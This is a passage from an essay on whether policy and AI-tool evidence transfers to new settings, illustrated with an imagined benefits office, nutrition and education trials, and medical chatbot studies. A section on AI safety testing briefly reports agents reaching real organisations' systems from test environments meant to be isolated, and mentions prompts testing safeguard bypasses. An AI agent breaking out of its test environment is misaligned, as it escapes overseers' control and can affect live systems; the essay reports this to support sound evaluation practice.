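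This calculation assumes that time makes the difference. If caseworkers in the first office had time mainly when cases were simple, simplicity may be the real support factor, and giving the city's staff more time for hard cases might achieve nothing. The office could test this by giving a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers fewer letters each day.

The equation also shows which differences between offices the manager can ignore. If the city's staff are more experienced, and their experience adds 5 points with or without the assistant, those points are part of $w$ and cancel out. Experience matters only if it changes what the assistant adds, as it would if experienced staff were better at spotting faulty drafts.

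When the assistant needs several support factors at once, the manager has to know how often they occur together. For example, caseworkers might have time in 60% of cases, and the file might be complete in 80%. Both conditions would hold in 48% of cases if they were unrelated, but the share could be anywhere from 40% to 60% if they were related.

### Tracing the process step by step

Cartwright uses the term *horizontal search* for finding out what other factors operate alongside a policy, in the study and in the target. She organises this search around the step-by-step account of the process mentioned earlier, which planners call a *theory of change*.

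In *Does this policy work here?*, Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025) have the planner write down the policy, the outcome, and the main events that must happen in between. For each step, she asks what must be present for one event to lead to the next. She also lists *derailers*, which would stop the step, *detractors*, which would weaken it, and *safeguards*, which would keep both out.

She should also describe what the cause does at each step, because the same step can happen in different ways. One of their examples is a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados. A higher price might reduce sales because shoppers no longer think the drinks are worth the money, which requires them to notice the price and mind paying it. Or it might remind them of the health warnings that accompanied the tax, which requires them to care about their health, connect the price with the tax and remember the warnings.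 A price rise too small to put anyone off could still work as a reminder, but only in a country that had run a health campaign.

For the city office, the manager's first attempt might look like this:

| Step | What must be present | What could stop or weaken it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter and file reach the assistant | Prompt scanning and up-to-date files | A scanning backlog | No drafting from incomplete files |
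| The assistant drafts a reply with the right rule and figures | Current regulations, and letters of a kind it handles well | New benefit rates that the vendor has not yet added | A test on twenty old letters after every rule change |
| The caseworker finds and corrects any errors | Time, the file, and knowledge of the rules | A daily target for letters sent | A lower target for letters that need corrections |
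| The office pays the right amount | Corrections entered in the payment system | Figures copied automatically from the uncorrected draft | A weekly comparison of letters with payments |

Someone who knows the office has to help fill in the second column. Cartwright describes a phone app for nutrition clinics in Indonesia that used children's weight and other measurements to judge whether they were growing normally. The app could help only if the health workers could use it. Most of them were untrained volunteers, which a designer used to trained nurses might not have considered, so the planners needed evidence that the workers could use the app, such as attendance at a training course.

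Some facts about a step are stronger evidence than others. If the cause will be absent, or a necessary support factor is missing and has no substitute, the step will fail. If both the cause and the effect occur, the step has only weak support, because something else may have produced the effect. Cartwright and colleagues therefore also look for rival causes and check whether the effect has the expected size and timing. The manager can't observe most effects before she buys the assistant, so she must rely mainly on support factors and derailers. But she may be able to reject the plan quickly if, for instance, the city's caseworkers can't open the case file and the draft on the same computer.

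A correct account of one process can still give a wrong prediction, because the same cause may also affect the outcome through another process. The philosopher Germund Hesslow's example is the contraceptive pill, which can cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancy, another cause of blood clots. Likewise, the assistant might improve letters by the route in the table but also lead the council to cut the office's staff. The manager should trace the most likely harmful process as carefully as the one she hopes for.

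### How doubts add up

Suppose the manager reduces her table to five conditions and thinks each is 90% likely to hold. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. If they are not, it could be anywhere between 50% and 90%. It is 50% if no two conditions ever fail together, because the five 10% chances of failure then add up. It is 90% if they always fail together, as they might if only a staff shortage could make any of them fail. The probability of the least likely condition is therefore again only an upper limit, and a manager who took 90% as her estimate would usually be too confident.

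The calculation also shows where more work would be useful. If one condition were 50% likely to hold and the other four were each 90% likely, the chance of all five holding would be 33%. Raising the doubtful condition to 90% would increase that chance to 59%, while raising one of the others to 99% would increase it only to 36%.

A longer list can make a plan look worse even when the facts haven't changed. If the manager split her five conditions into twenty and gave each a 95% chance, multiplying them would give the plan a 36% chance. To avoid this, she should estimate how likely each condition is *given that the earlier ones hold*. For example, someone who had kept the files up to date and cleared the backlog would probably also have time to check drafts.

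The manager should not multiply the 59% by the 73% chance of a sufficient gain that she calculated from the six offices' results. Some of these conditions probably failed in some of those offices too, so she would be counting the same doubts twice. Cartwright and colleagues grade the evidence for each step as weak, moderate or strong instead of using numbers, because planners rarely have good grounds for exact probabilities. That is sensible for the final verdict, but the 59% is still a useful warning that a plan may be unsafe even when each of its five assumptions is fairly safe.

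### Class sizes in California and contract teachers in Kenya

A policy can undermine a condition it depends on. In Project STAR, a randomised experiment that began in Tennessee in 1985, pupils in classes of 13 to 17 learned more than pupils in classes of 22 to 25. In 1996, California began paying schools to reduce class sizes in the earliest grades from about 30 pupils to 20. The state then ran short of trained teachers because every district was hiring at once.

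*Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin, 2009) reports a more mixed result than Cartwright describes. Smaller classes raised third-grade scores, but less effective teaching offset part of the gain in some schools and all of it in others. A planner who studied only the Tennessee schools could easily have left teacher supply off her list, because it had not been a problem there.

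In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested whether the effect of hiring extra teachers on fixed-term contracts depended on who ran the programme. Earlier trials, many of them run by charities, had found that such teachers improved learning at low cost, partly because a teacher whose contract may not be renewed has a reason to work hard. Of 192 state primary schools, the researchers randomly chose 64 to get a contract teacher through the charity World Vision Kenya, 64 to get one through the government on an identical contract, and 64 to get none.

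The extra teacher raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations when the charity ran the program, but the effect was indistinguishable from zero when the government ran it. Differences in the teachers' recorded characteristics explained little of the gap.

J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, lists several differences in how the two organisations ran the programme:

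| | Charity | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Contract teachers present in class | 72.7% | 62.8% |
| Average delay in salaries | 2 months | 3 months |
| Schools that had a monitoring visit | 96.1% | 85% |

Politics probably mattered too. Four months after the pilot began, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. Teachers in the government's part of the trial were less likely than those in the charity's part to believe that their contracts depended on performance. If they expected permanent jobs anyway, the contract gave them less reason to work hard, even though its wording was the same.

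The trial is strong evidence that it mattered who ran the programme, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers randomly assigned schools to the charity or the government, but they did not randomly assign salary delays or teachers' beliefs. Only the delays, not the monitoring visits, were significantly linked to less improvement in test scores. The trial also does not show that the programme needs a charity. Government-run schools with higher pay, central hiring and training for school committees gained 0.53 standard deviations, according to J-PAL, although the researchers assigned only four schools to that combination.

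### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, is a widely cited early case of an accurate AI system meeting difficult working conditions. The system examined photographs of the retina and had matched specialists in laboratory tests. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Emma Beede and colleagues, 2020) describes its use in 11 Thai clinics.

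The process had more steps than the laboratory tests covered. A nurse had to take a clear photograph and upload it, the system had to grade it, and a patient with signs of disease had to travel to a specialist. Of the 1,838 images that nurses put through the system in the first six months, it rejected 21% as too poor to grade. Some clinics had no room dark enough for good photographs, and slow internet connections held up the queue. The system rejected poor images to avoid wrong diagnoses, but a rejection could send a patient with healthy eyes on an unnecessary journey to a specialist.

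The accuracy figure could be correct for clear photographs and still be of little use for predicting how many patients the clinics would screen successfully. Better lighting might have helped the clinics more than a more accurate model.

### Medical chatbots and the people who use them

Many of the conditions missing in the Thai clinics were physical, while those missing in Bean and colleagues' trial of medical chatbots mostly concerned what users wrote and how they interpreted the replies. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that models working alone identified the right medical condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

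Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two people who had the same scenario, a bleed on the brain. One told the chatbot about the "worst headache ever" and was correctly advised to go to hospital. The other wrote of a "terrible" headache, and the chatbot recommended lying down in a dark room. Doctors learn to ask the questions that would have established how serious the headache was. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A scenario written by a doctor already contains the information that a doctor would otherwise have to get by questioning the patient.

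Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used data from the trial to estimate how much of the drop occurs at each stage:

| What the researchers compared | Correct conditions | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to a doctor's full description | 95% | |
| The model's answer to one message written by a patient | 83% | 12 |
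| The model's answer in a conversation with a patient | 64% | 19 |
| The participant's own answer after the conversation | 34% | 30 |

The first two drops, 31 points in total, come from what Raman and colleagues call *task assumptions*, which are about whether the test resembles the conversations people will have. Researchers can check these by collecting real conversations and then write a better test. The last 30 points come from *outcome assumptions*, such as the assumption that users will act on a correct answer. Collecting conversations can't settle these, because the evidence is what people do afterwards.

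The distinction is useful, but the figures are rough. The last 30 points are what remained after the first two steps, so they include the effect of any other difference between the tests and the trial. The order of the steps can also change the result. If a user leaves out a symptom and would have ignored the right answer anyway, correcting either fault alone would not help, and which fault the loss is attributed to depends on the order of the calculation. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that one trial cannot show how large these gaps usually are.

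It is also unclear how to interpret the 30 points. In a shorter account of their work, Raman and colleagues give the example of a patient who dismisses a correct diagnosis. But the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the models often mixed good and bad suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart. A developer might try to make the chatbot more persuasive if users distrust good advice, but that could make things worse if users cannot tell which advice is good.

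Raman and colleagues propose that test designers publish a *BenchmarkCard*, a short form that states what the test assumes. The designers record who wrote the questions, whether each question contains all the information needed, whether the test allows a conversation, whether the model's answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome they measured. Someone considering using the system then notes which assumptions hold in the new setting. According to the card for the medical scenarios, seven physicians with an average of 24 years' experience wrote or reviewed the questions, while the intended users are patients who write their own. Nobody has yet shown that the cards lead to better decisions.

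The manager could check her task assumptions by running the assistant on two hundred of the city's old letters. To check the outcome assumptions, she has to observe what her caseworkers do with the drafts, not just ask what they think of the assistant. Raman and colleagues cite a trial by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers preferred notes written with AI help but became no better at giving medical tests to the patients who needed them.

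She can't assume that trained caseworkers will do better than members of the public, because training is not always enough. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well on its own.

A result can depend as much on the form of the test as on the people in it. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that six models underestimated emergencies 17% of the time on one set of prompts. When the researchers put the same clinical questions in patients' language, let the models answer in prose, and counted advice such as "get seen today, emergency department if it gets worse" as an underestimate, the rate was 50%. Anyone relying on either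 figure needs to know whether the scoring rule matches what would count as a failure in the new setting.

Newer chatbots may avoid some of these problems. Bean and colleagues tested Llama 3, Command R and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, OpenAI says its current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. That could reduce the losses during the conversation, but the figure is the company's own and does not measure whether users now recognise a correct answer.

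### When the conditions are unknown

Cartwright's objection to relying on trials, described earlier, also applies to a horizontal search, because researchers run trials when many causes are unknown, and nobody can check a new setting for causes they don't know about. Part of the answer is in her own equation. Many of the unknown causes may belong in $w$, which means they influence how often an office settles cases correctly but don't change what the assistant adds. They would still bias a comparison between offices that chose the assistant and offices that did not. The manager needs to know only about the causes that affect $\beta$. Someone may know too little about why claims go wrong to do without a trial, but still have a fairly good idea of when a draft reply helps.

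She can also measure the result of a step without knowing everything that affects it. Suppose she gives the city's caseworkers faulty drafts, and they correct as many as caseworkers in a successful office did. Error-spotting may depend on morale, lighting, training and several things nobody has thought of, but their combined effect on this step was much the same in both offices. The main weakness is that caseworkers who know about the test may check more carefully than usual.

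The objection is strongest where the conditions appear only after a policy has expanded. A small pilot in California would not have caused a shortage of teachers, and the union in Kenya was reacting to 18,000 new contracts, not to the few in the experiment. Measuring each step in a pilot would have missed both problems. Cartwright calls trial results "practically useless" when important causes are unknown. That is too harsh for an office that buys one more copy of a tested product, but closer to the truth for a government that plans to introduce it everywhere at once.

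### The extrapolator's circle

Measuring steps in the target setting seems to defeat the purpose of using evidence from elsewhere. The philosopher Daniel Steel discussed this problem, the *extrapolator's circle*, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To use a result from one place in another, we need to know that the two places work similarly enough. But if we already know how the second place works, we don't need the result from the first.

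Steel replies that we can compare the two mechanisms without fully understanding the second. First, researchers learn in detail how the cause produces its effect in the setting they can study. Then they compare the two settings only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. A late stage is often the best one to compare, because any important difference earlier in the process should be detectable there.

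One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that grows on food. It causes liver cancer in rats, but mice are highly resistant, and researchers could not ethically feed it to people to find out which animal was the better guide. The liver turns aflatoxin into a compound that damages DNA, and mice neutralise this compound much more effectively than rats. Humans are more like rats than like mice at these stages, so the result in rats is the better guide to whether aflatoxin causes cancer in people.

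The city office can escape the circle in the same way, because comparing one stage takes far fewer cases than a new trial. In the first invented example, caseworkers correctly settled 40% of the cases with faulty drafts in one office and 15% in another, which reduced the gain from 51 cases per 1,000 to 6. With 100 faulty drafts, the manager could estimate the city's rate with a standard error of at most 5 points, which is small enough to tell 40% from 15%. A trial of 100 cases, half with the assistant and half without, would have a standard error of about 8 points, which is larger than the 5.1-point gain she wants to detect.

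This works only if she compares the right stages. In *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson (2013) object that knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete, and that even well-understood mechanisms can produce unexpected results. Steel's comparison is also better at showing that an effect will probably occur than at predicting its size. Both points are reasons to treat the comparison as one piece of evidence, but not to go back to assuming that the offices are alike.

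Cartwright doubts that applying a detailed account of one place directly to another works well, because the details that mattered in the first may not matter in the second. In one office, caseworkers may have had time to check the figures because few letters arrive on Fridays. The city office may have no quiet day, but it could give each caseworker fewer letters or assign a second person to do the checking. She recommends restating each condition more generally and then asking what would meet it in the new setting.

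## Saying what the abstract finding means locally

*Translation* means working out what an abstract description means in the target setting, and whether the setting fits it. A large nutrition programme in Bangladesh is Cartwright's main example of what can happen when planners skip this step, although people still disagree about how badly it failed and why.

### The Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project

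The project ran from 1995 to 2002 with a budget of $67.4 million, most of it lent by the World Bank. According to the World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), planners modelled it on a project in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, reputed to be one of the most successful in the world. Village women with some training weighed children under two and plotted their weights on a growth chart. If a child was growing too slowly or was severely underweight, the project provided extra food and advised the mother on nutrition. Pregnant women could get food and advice too.

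The planners expected most of the benefit to come from the advice. Many children were malnourished even in the richest fifth of families, which suggested that poverty was not the only cause. Some women also believed in "eating down", or eating less during pregnancy.

The project's own monitoring showed large falls in severe malnutrition, and in 1998 the Bank decided to extend the approach to the whole country before anyone had evaluated it thoroughly. Howard White, who later led the Bank's assessment, reports in *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation* (2009) that a comparison with similar areas outside the project found no significant effect on nutritional status overall, though the most malnourished children did benefit. Malnutrition was falling across Bangladesh because rice yields and incomes were rising and rice was getting cheaper.

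Cartwright asks which general principle the planners could have carried from the earlier successes to Bangladesh. She considers three, which I paraphrase here in order:

1. If mothers know more about nutrition and receive supplementary food, their children will be better nourished.
2. If mothers know more about nutrition and have enough resources to act on it, their children will be better nourished.
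3. A child will be better nourished if the people who learn about nutrition have enough resources to act on it, control what food the household gets, control who eats it, and put the child first in both decisions.

The first principle failed in Bangladesh because the food often didn't add to what the women and children ate. Some families gave it to the child in place of a normal meal, and some gave it to another family member. In the World Bank's data, 32% of women said they had shared their supplement, and many of those who hadn't ate no more than usual during pregnancy. The project's design required people to eat the food at the feeding sessions, but at least half the women and a quarter of the children ate it at home.

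The second principle replaces "supplementary food" with "enough resources". A food parcel may provide enough resources in one place and not in another, and food is not the only resource that matters. In the project areas, 94% of women said they knew they should avoid hard work during pregnancy, but only 53% avoided it. *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition*, a later evaluation of the project, attributes such gaps between knowledge and practice to a shortage of resources, including time, which a food parcel doesn't provide.

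The word "mothers" is the weak point of the second principle. In rural Bangladesh, men do the shopping, and a sizeable minority of wives live with their mother-in-law, who runs the women's part of the household. White found that these wives were less likely to take part in the project in more conservative areas. One group of women told investigators that "when our mothers-in-law have passed then perhaps we will do these things". The Bank's appraisal document for the project had mentioned mothers 35 times, and husbands and mothers-in-law once each.

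So the third principle identifies the people who need the advice by what they control. In some households that might be the mother, but in many Bangladeshi households it would be her husband, her mother-in-law or several people together.

Cartwright fitted this principle to a failure that had already happened, so that failure is not much of a test of it. A later project in Bangladesh offers some independent support. *Admissible evidence in the court of development evaluation* estimates that the charity CARE's SHOUHARDO project, which combined direct nutritional help with work on poverty, sanitation and inequality between women and men, reduced stunting among young children by about 4.5 percentage points a year. But because the project did all of this at once, its success does not show that women's control over food was the important part.

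### How badly the project failed, and why

Five groups evaluated the project's effect on nutrition: a team from the University of Dhaka and Tufts University, the charity Save the Children UK, Bangladesh's planning ministry, two doctoral students at Cambridge, and the World Bank itself. The World Bank assessment compares their results:

| Evaluators | Result for children |
|---|---|
| Dhaka and Tufts | Severe malnutrition fell by 61% and moderate malnutrition rose by 21%, but the difference from other areas was significant only at the midpoint |
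| Save the Children UK | Severe malnutrition 11% in project areas and 12% elsewhere, moderate 35% and 36%, neither difference significant |
| Planning ministry | No difference between project areas and others |
| Cambridge students | No significant weight gain among children who received food |
| World Bank | At the end, severe malnutrition 0.2 points lower than in matched areas, and moderate malnutrition 1.2 points lower |

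The project had aimed to cut severe malnutrition by 40% and moderate malnutrition by 25%.

The project's defenders disputed the evidence. Save the Children UK's *Thin on the Ground* had compared project areas with others after six years and found no difference in malnutrition. Levinson and Rohde (2005), responding to a journal article that drew on this survey, objected that the comparison areas were next to the project areas, so the project's advice could have spread to them and hidden its effect. They also pointed out that nobody had measured malnutrition in both groups at the start, even though it varied widely between subdistricts.

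Both objections are reasonable, but they are weaker against the World Bank's analysis, which took its comparison areas from a national survey and matched them to the project areas. That analysis also found very little effect. The Bank's own descriptions of the result are not quite consistent. White's later paper reports no significant impact, his 2005 assessment reports significant but very small improvements, and a separate World Bank impact evaluation from the same year concludes that the project improved nutrition by less than planned. "A small effect at best" is therefore a safer summary than "no effect".

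The cause of the failure is also in doubt. The 2005 assessment attributes the contrast with Tamil Nadu to weak implementation, particularly poor training. Nearly 70% of the children who qualified for food did not get it. When evaluators showed ten village workers four sample growth charts, none could identify the child who was growing normally. Over a third of the women whose children received food had neither discussed nutrition with a worker nor attended a meeting about it.

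These figures weaken Cartwright's use of the case. Out of every 100 children who qualified, only about 30 were fed, and if a quarter of those ate at home, about 23 ate where a worker could see them. The mother-in-law's control of the kitchen can't explain why the other 70 weren't fed. Cartwright's explanation also requires that mothers controlled their families' food in the successful projects, which needs separate evidence. And the success in Tamil Nadu may have been smaller than people believed. A World Bank study in 1994 credited that project with most of the fall in malnutrition there, but White says that nobody had studied it rigorously by later standards.

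Still, weak implementation can also come from failing to work out what a finding means locally. In Bangladesh, trained workers did weigh each child, but their training did not enable them to decide which children needed food. A planner who had asked what the training needed to enable workers to do there could have discovered this with four sample charts.

### The failure of enrichment

Cartwright argues that no rule for translating between abstract and concrete descriptions, such as "a food parcel counts as extra food", is fully dependable, because of what the philosopher John Perry calls the *failure of enrichment*. An abstract feature $A$ may consist in a concrete arrangement $M$ in circumstances $C$, but no longer do so when a further fact $C'$ also holds, even though $C'$ is compatible with $C$.

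Most generalisations, unlike this one, still hold when we add details to the case. If every letter longer than two pages goes out late, then so does every such letter written on a Tuesday. But giving a child a food parcel means giving her more food only if her other meals stay the same. If her family now gives her brother her dinner, the parcel no longer means more food for her. If the parcel also contains more than the dinner did, she is getting more food after all.

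Cartwright finds the same pattern in ethics. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire used to tell audiences about interrogating a young French fascist during the Second World War. The prisoner's captors were going to execute him, but told Hampshire he could falsely promise the man his life in exchange for information. Audiences mostly agreed on whether Hampshire should lie, but their verdict changed from one telling to another as he added details. Perry's own example is whether a particular set of movements counts as eating a Brussels sprout, which also depends on how fully one describes the circumstances.

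Even if we listed exceptions to the rule, we would never know that the list was complete. Adding "as long as nothing else interferes" would make the rule true, but it wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. Cartwright concludes that science can offer only rules of thumb here, and that applying them takes both theory and local knowledge.

Most further facts about a setting don't affect whether the finding holds there, so translating it into local terms isn't guesswork. A theory of how the arrangement works helps to identify the few facts that might matter. For example, if a food parcel works by increasing what a child eats, a planner should ask whether she will be given less at other meals, but needn't ask about the colour of the packaging.

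People who know a theory well can still misjudge what it means in a particular setting. Cartwright gives the example of economists who study how insurers could encourage people on the Florida coast to make their homes safer, for instance by rebuilding the roof. The economists assume that owners maximise *utility*, an abstract measure of how much people value an outcome, and usually treat money as utility. But a rich owner may care more about avoiding months with builders in the house than about any discount an insurer could realistically offer. The prediction could then be wrong even if the theory that people pursue what they value is correct.

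### Measuring the same quality in different places

Translation also runs into the conflict described earlier between abstract terms and comparable measurements. A simple count, such as exam passes, can miss the quality of interest, but a definition that is accurate everywhere may not tell anyone what to count. One of Cartwright's examples is the economist Amartya Sen's proposal to measure how well people can flourish by the number of lives worth living that are open to them. This allows for people flourishing in different ways, but it gives researchers very little guidance on how to measure it.

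A study of AI models that rate teaching shows how a convenient measure can miss the quality it is meant to capture. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) gave 16 leading language models transcripts of mathematics lessons from American primary schools and asked them to rate the teaching on seven scales. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons from video. The study also had *value-added* scores, which estimate how much more a teacher's pupils learned in a year than similar pupils would be expected to learn.

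For each pair of lessons, they checked whether a model ranked the two in the same order as the experts did, and whether that order matched the value-added scores. Models that agreed more with the experts did not agree correspondingly more with the value-added scores, and in many cases their ratings were more negatively related to learning. Someone who chose a model for its agreement with experts could therefore end up with a worse guide to which classes learned more.

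The result is limited because value-added scores are noisy, they cover a whole year while a transcript covers part of a lesson, and the models could not see the classroom. But the scores were the closest available measure of what schools want teaching to achieve, and a buyer who looked only at expert agreement would not have noticed the problem.

The city benefits office can use a simple count if it checks locally that the count tracks the quality of reviews. In the invented case, the assistant's software records each time a caseworker clicks "approved". The manager could have a supervisor check fifty approved letters against their files. If many contain wrong figures, the manager will know that a click doesn't amount to a review in her office.

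### A translation table for human review

Three of the six offices that tried the assistant reported that "a caseworker reviews every draft" against the case file. The manager can divide this description into parts and translate each one separately. The entries below are invented:

| Part of the description | What it was in the three offices | What would count in the city office | Evidence that it is present | Who would know |
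|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A caseworker" | Permanent staff who decided claims themselves | Anyone able to decide the claim without the draft | Staff records and a sample of past decisions | Team leaders |
| "Reviews": minutes per case | About 10 minutes for each draft | Enough time to compare every figure with the file | Timings from an ordinary week and a busy one | Caseworkers |
| "Reviews": access to the file | A paper file on the desk | The draft and the complete file open side by side | A trial on twenty recent cases | Caseworkers and IT staff |
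| "Reviews": authority to reject | Caseworkers could discard a draft and write their own letter | The same, with no penalty for missing the daily target as a result | Records of rejected drafts and of what happened next | Caseworkers, when their managers are not in the room |
| "Every draft" | No letter went out unchecked | The same, including during staff holidays and for urgent payments | Letters sent compared with reviews recorded | IT staff and the post room |

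The second row takes some arithmetic. Suppose the city office has ten caseworkers who can each spend five hours a day on checking, and the assistant produces 400 drafts a day. They have 3,000 minutes, or 7.5 minutes per draft, compared with 10 in the three offices. But if 240 of the drafts are simple ones that take 4 minutes each, 2,040 minutes remain for the other 160, or nearly 13 minutes each. The office could therefore give difficult drafts more time than the three offices did, even though its average is lower. Matching their 10-minute average would take 4,000 minutes a day, which would require four more caseworkers.

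A sudden increase in output can ruin such a plan. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of proposed code changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, and people stopped reviewing many of the changes. If the city office starts using the assistant to answer letters it used to leave for weeks, the 400 drafts could become 600, and the average time per draft would drop to 5 minutes.

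Authority to reject is harder to verify, because a low rejection rate could mean either that the drafts are good or that caseworkers don't feel free to refuse them. Knowing how accurate the drafts are would help the manager tell which. In the office with the fullest report, 18% of drafts were faulty. If the city office has the same fault rate and its caseworkers reject or correct only 2% of drafts, they must be letting through at least 16 of every 18 faulty ones.

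Reviewers who have time, access and authority may still miss errors. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six cases to diagnose, along with suggestions from a language model. All the physicians had taken a course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output, and they could ignore the suggestions. Average accuracy was about 85% among those who received only correct suggestions, and about 73% among those whose suggestions contained planted errors in three of the six cases. The trial was small and used written cases, so the drop may be larger or smaller for caseworkers. Still, the result suggests that the manager should count a review as real only if her staff catch errors.

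If she had a second AI model do the checking, the check wouldn't be independent just because another company made the model. In Hardy and Kim's study, the models' ratings were much more similar to one another than to the experts' ratings, and relying on cases where all the models agreed made the mismatch with pupils' learning worse. If models also miss the same things when reading benefits letters, the second could approve the first one's mistakes.

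The last column of the table matters because managers often don't know what happens in practice. In Bangladesh, the project's fieldworkers and the women it served told evaluators that the advice needed to reach other family members. White recommends that evaluators ask how an average villager will hear about a project and why she would take part. The manager could similarly ask what a caseworker will do with a draft late on a Friday afternoon.

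### Safety and isolation in AI tests

Tests of AI safety in several languages face the same problem, since a request that is harmful in one country may be harmless, or mean something else, in another. Singapore led a joint exercise in which members of an international network of government AI safety institutes tested two models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. How well the safeguards worked varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of AI graders compared with human ones.

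The institutes concluded that testers need translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for the people who grade the answers. A literal translation may change how difficult a test is or how harmful a request is. If a model scores worse in one language, it may be less safe in that language, or the translated prompts may differ slightly in meaning. A score in English is therefore weak evidence of how safe the model will be for claimants who write in Telugu, and even a test in Telugu needs a grader who knows which answers would be harmful in that community.

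"Isolated" also needs a local definition, because what counts as isolation depends on what the system can do. A separate test account may be enough for a chatbot that only returns text, but not for an agent that can run programs and use other services. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to isolate a test environment well enough that tests do not unexpectedly affect live systems or connected services. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed evaluations in which AI agents had reached real organisations' systems from environments that should have been isolated.

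Isolation can conflict with the realism that the same guide recommends, because each connection added to a test environment may create another route out of it. One way to reconcile the two is to reproduce the tools inside the test environment, as the guide suggests. Someone still has to confirm that the copies aren't connected to anything real, and a network engineer is more likely to know that than the author of the test.

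### Copying the form or preserving the function

If the same arrangement can mean different things in different places, copying a successful programme exactly may not reproduce what made it successful. Penelope Hawe, Alan Shiell and Therese Riley made this argument about trials of complex programmes in the *British Medical Journal* in 2004. Researchers in such trials usually try to standardise the *form*, so that every site does the same things. Hawe and her colleagues proposed standardising the *function*, the job that each part has to do, and letting sites choose how to do it. In a programme to prevent depression, for example, sites could inform patients in ways that suited the language and reading level of each community, instead of all handing out the same information kit.

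A programme can include the right component without that component doing its job. The project in Bangladesh included a forum for married couples, which might have brought husbands into discussions about food, but when evaluators visited, they found only wives there.

A planner who thinks about function may also choose a very different programme. Simulations in the World Bank's impact evaluation suggested that simply giving rice to families with children would have improved nutrition more than the project did and saved lives for just over $2,000 each, half the project's cost per life. Nobody tested this in the field, but giving rice would at least have depended less on who received the advice.

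The case for copying the form is that people often don't know which parts of a programme made it succeed. If the three successful offices printed each draft and checked it with a pen, the manager might decide that the function was "comparing the draft with the file" and move the process onto a screen. If staff noticed more errors on paper, she would have removed the part that mattered while believing that she had preserved the function. The word "function" is also flexible enough that an office that wanted to save money could claim that almost any glance at a draft served the same function as a review.

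*The transferability question*, a report on how ideas spread between places, suggests asking whether we know a promising idea's essential ingredients. That seems the right way to decide whether to copy a step's form or only preserve its function. If the manager knows why a step works, she can change its form to suit her office and test whether it still does its job. Otherwise, she should copy it closely unless she has a specific reason to think it means something different there. Form is most of what matters for a simple product such as a vaccine, whereas a programme of advice depends much more on who hears it and what they can do about it.

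### Whether localism makes evidence useless

A critic could object that this attention to local detail makes evidence from elsewhere seem useless. If "extra food", "review" and "isolated" mean something different in every place, then every office needs its own trial.

The economists Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster reply that people behave in similar ways in many places even when their circumstances differ. They recommend separating a general lesson about behaviour from the local conditions it needs. The Innovation Growth Lab's *Moving from confusing present to a more practical future* (2018), an account of a workshop on their framework, gives its four questions, which in slightly simpler words are:

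1. What is the theory behind the programme, broken into steps?
2. Do the local conditions hold for that theory to apply?
3. How strong is the evidence for the general change in behaviour?
4. What is the evidence that people here can carry out the programme well?

Different kinds of evidence can answer different questions. A local survey may be enough to answer the second question, while a trial in another country may be good evidence on the third.

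Bates and Glennerster describe a programme in Kenya that told teenage girls that older men were more likely than younger ones to have HIV. The girls had fewer pregnancies with older men afterwards. When officials in Rwanda considered the idea, a quick check of local conditions found that girls there already overestimated how many men were infected. The general lesson, that people change their behaviour when they learn about a risk, could be just as true in Rwanda, but accurate information might have made girls there less careful by lowering their estimate of the risk. The officials learned from the Kenyan trial which belief to ask about, and they could ask without running another trial.

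This is a good answer to the claim that evidence from one place can't be used in another, and it is close to Cartwright's view that a trial supports a shared principle and the rest has to come from other evidence. But someone still has to work out what the principle means locally. A person using the framework in Bangladesh could have written "mothers have enough food" as a local condition, confirmed that the parcels had arrived, and missed what families did with them. The participant who described the workshop found that even an invented case required excellent local knowledge, and that using the framework in practice could take a lot of resources.

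In the benefits office, the general lesson might be that people catch more errors in a draft when they have an independent record to compare it with and time to do so. The six trials and research on other kinds of checking can support that lesson, but only local evidence can show whether the city's case files are an independent record. If the assistant also writes the summaries at the front of each file, a caseworker who checks a draft against the summary isn't using an independent record.

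## Adjusting the numbers to the local mix of cases

Even if the assistant handled each kind of letter as well in the city as it did elsewhere, its overall score could be different there, because the city may get a different mix of letters. *Transport* means calculating a result for the target setting from study data, under stated assumptions. The simplest way to do it is to reweight the test scores:

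$$\text{expected local score} = \sum_k p_k\, s_k$$

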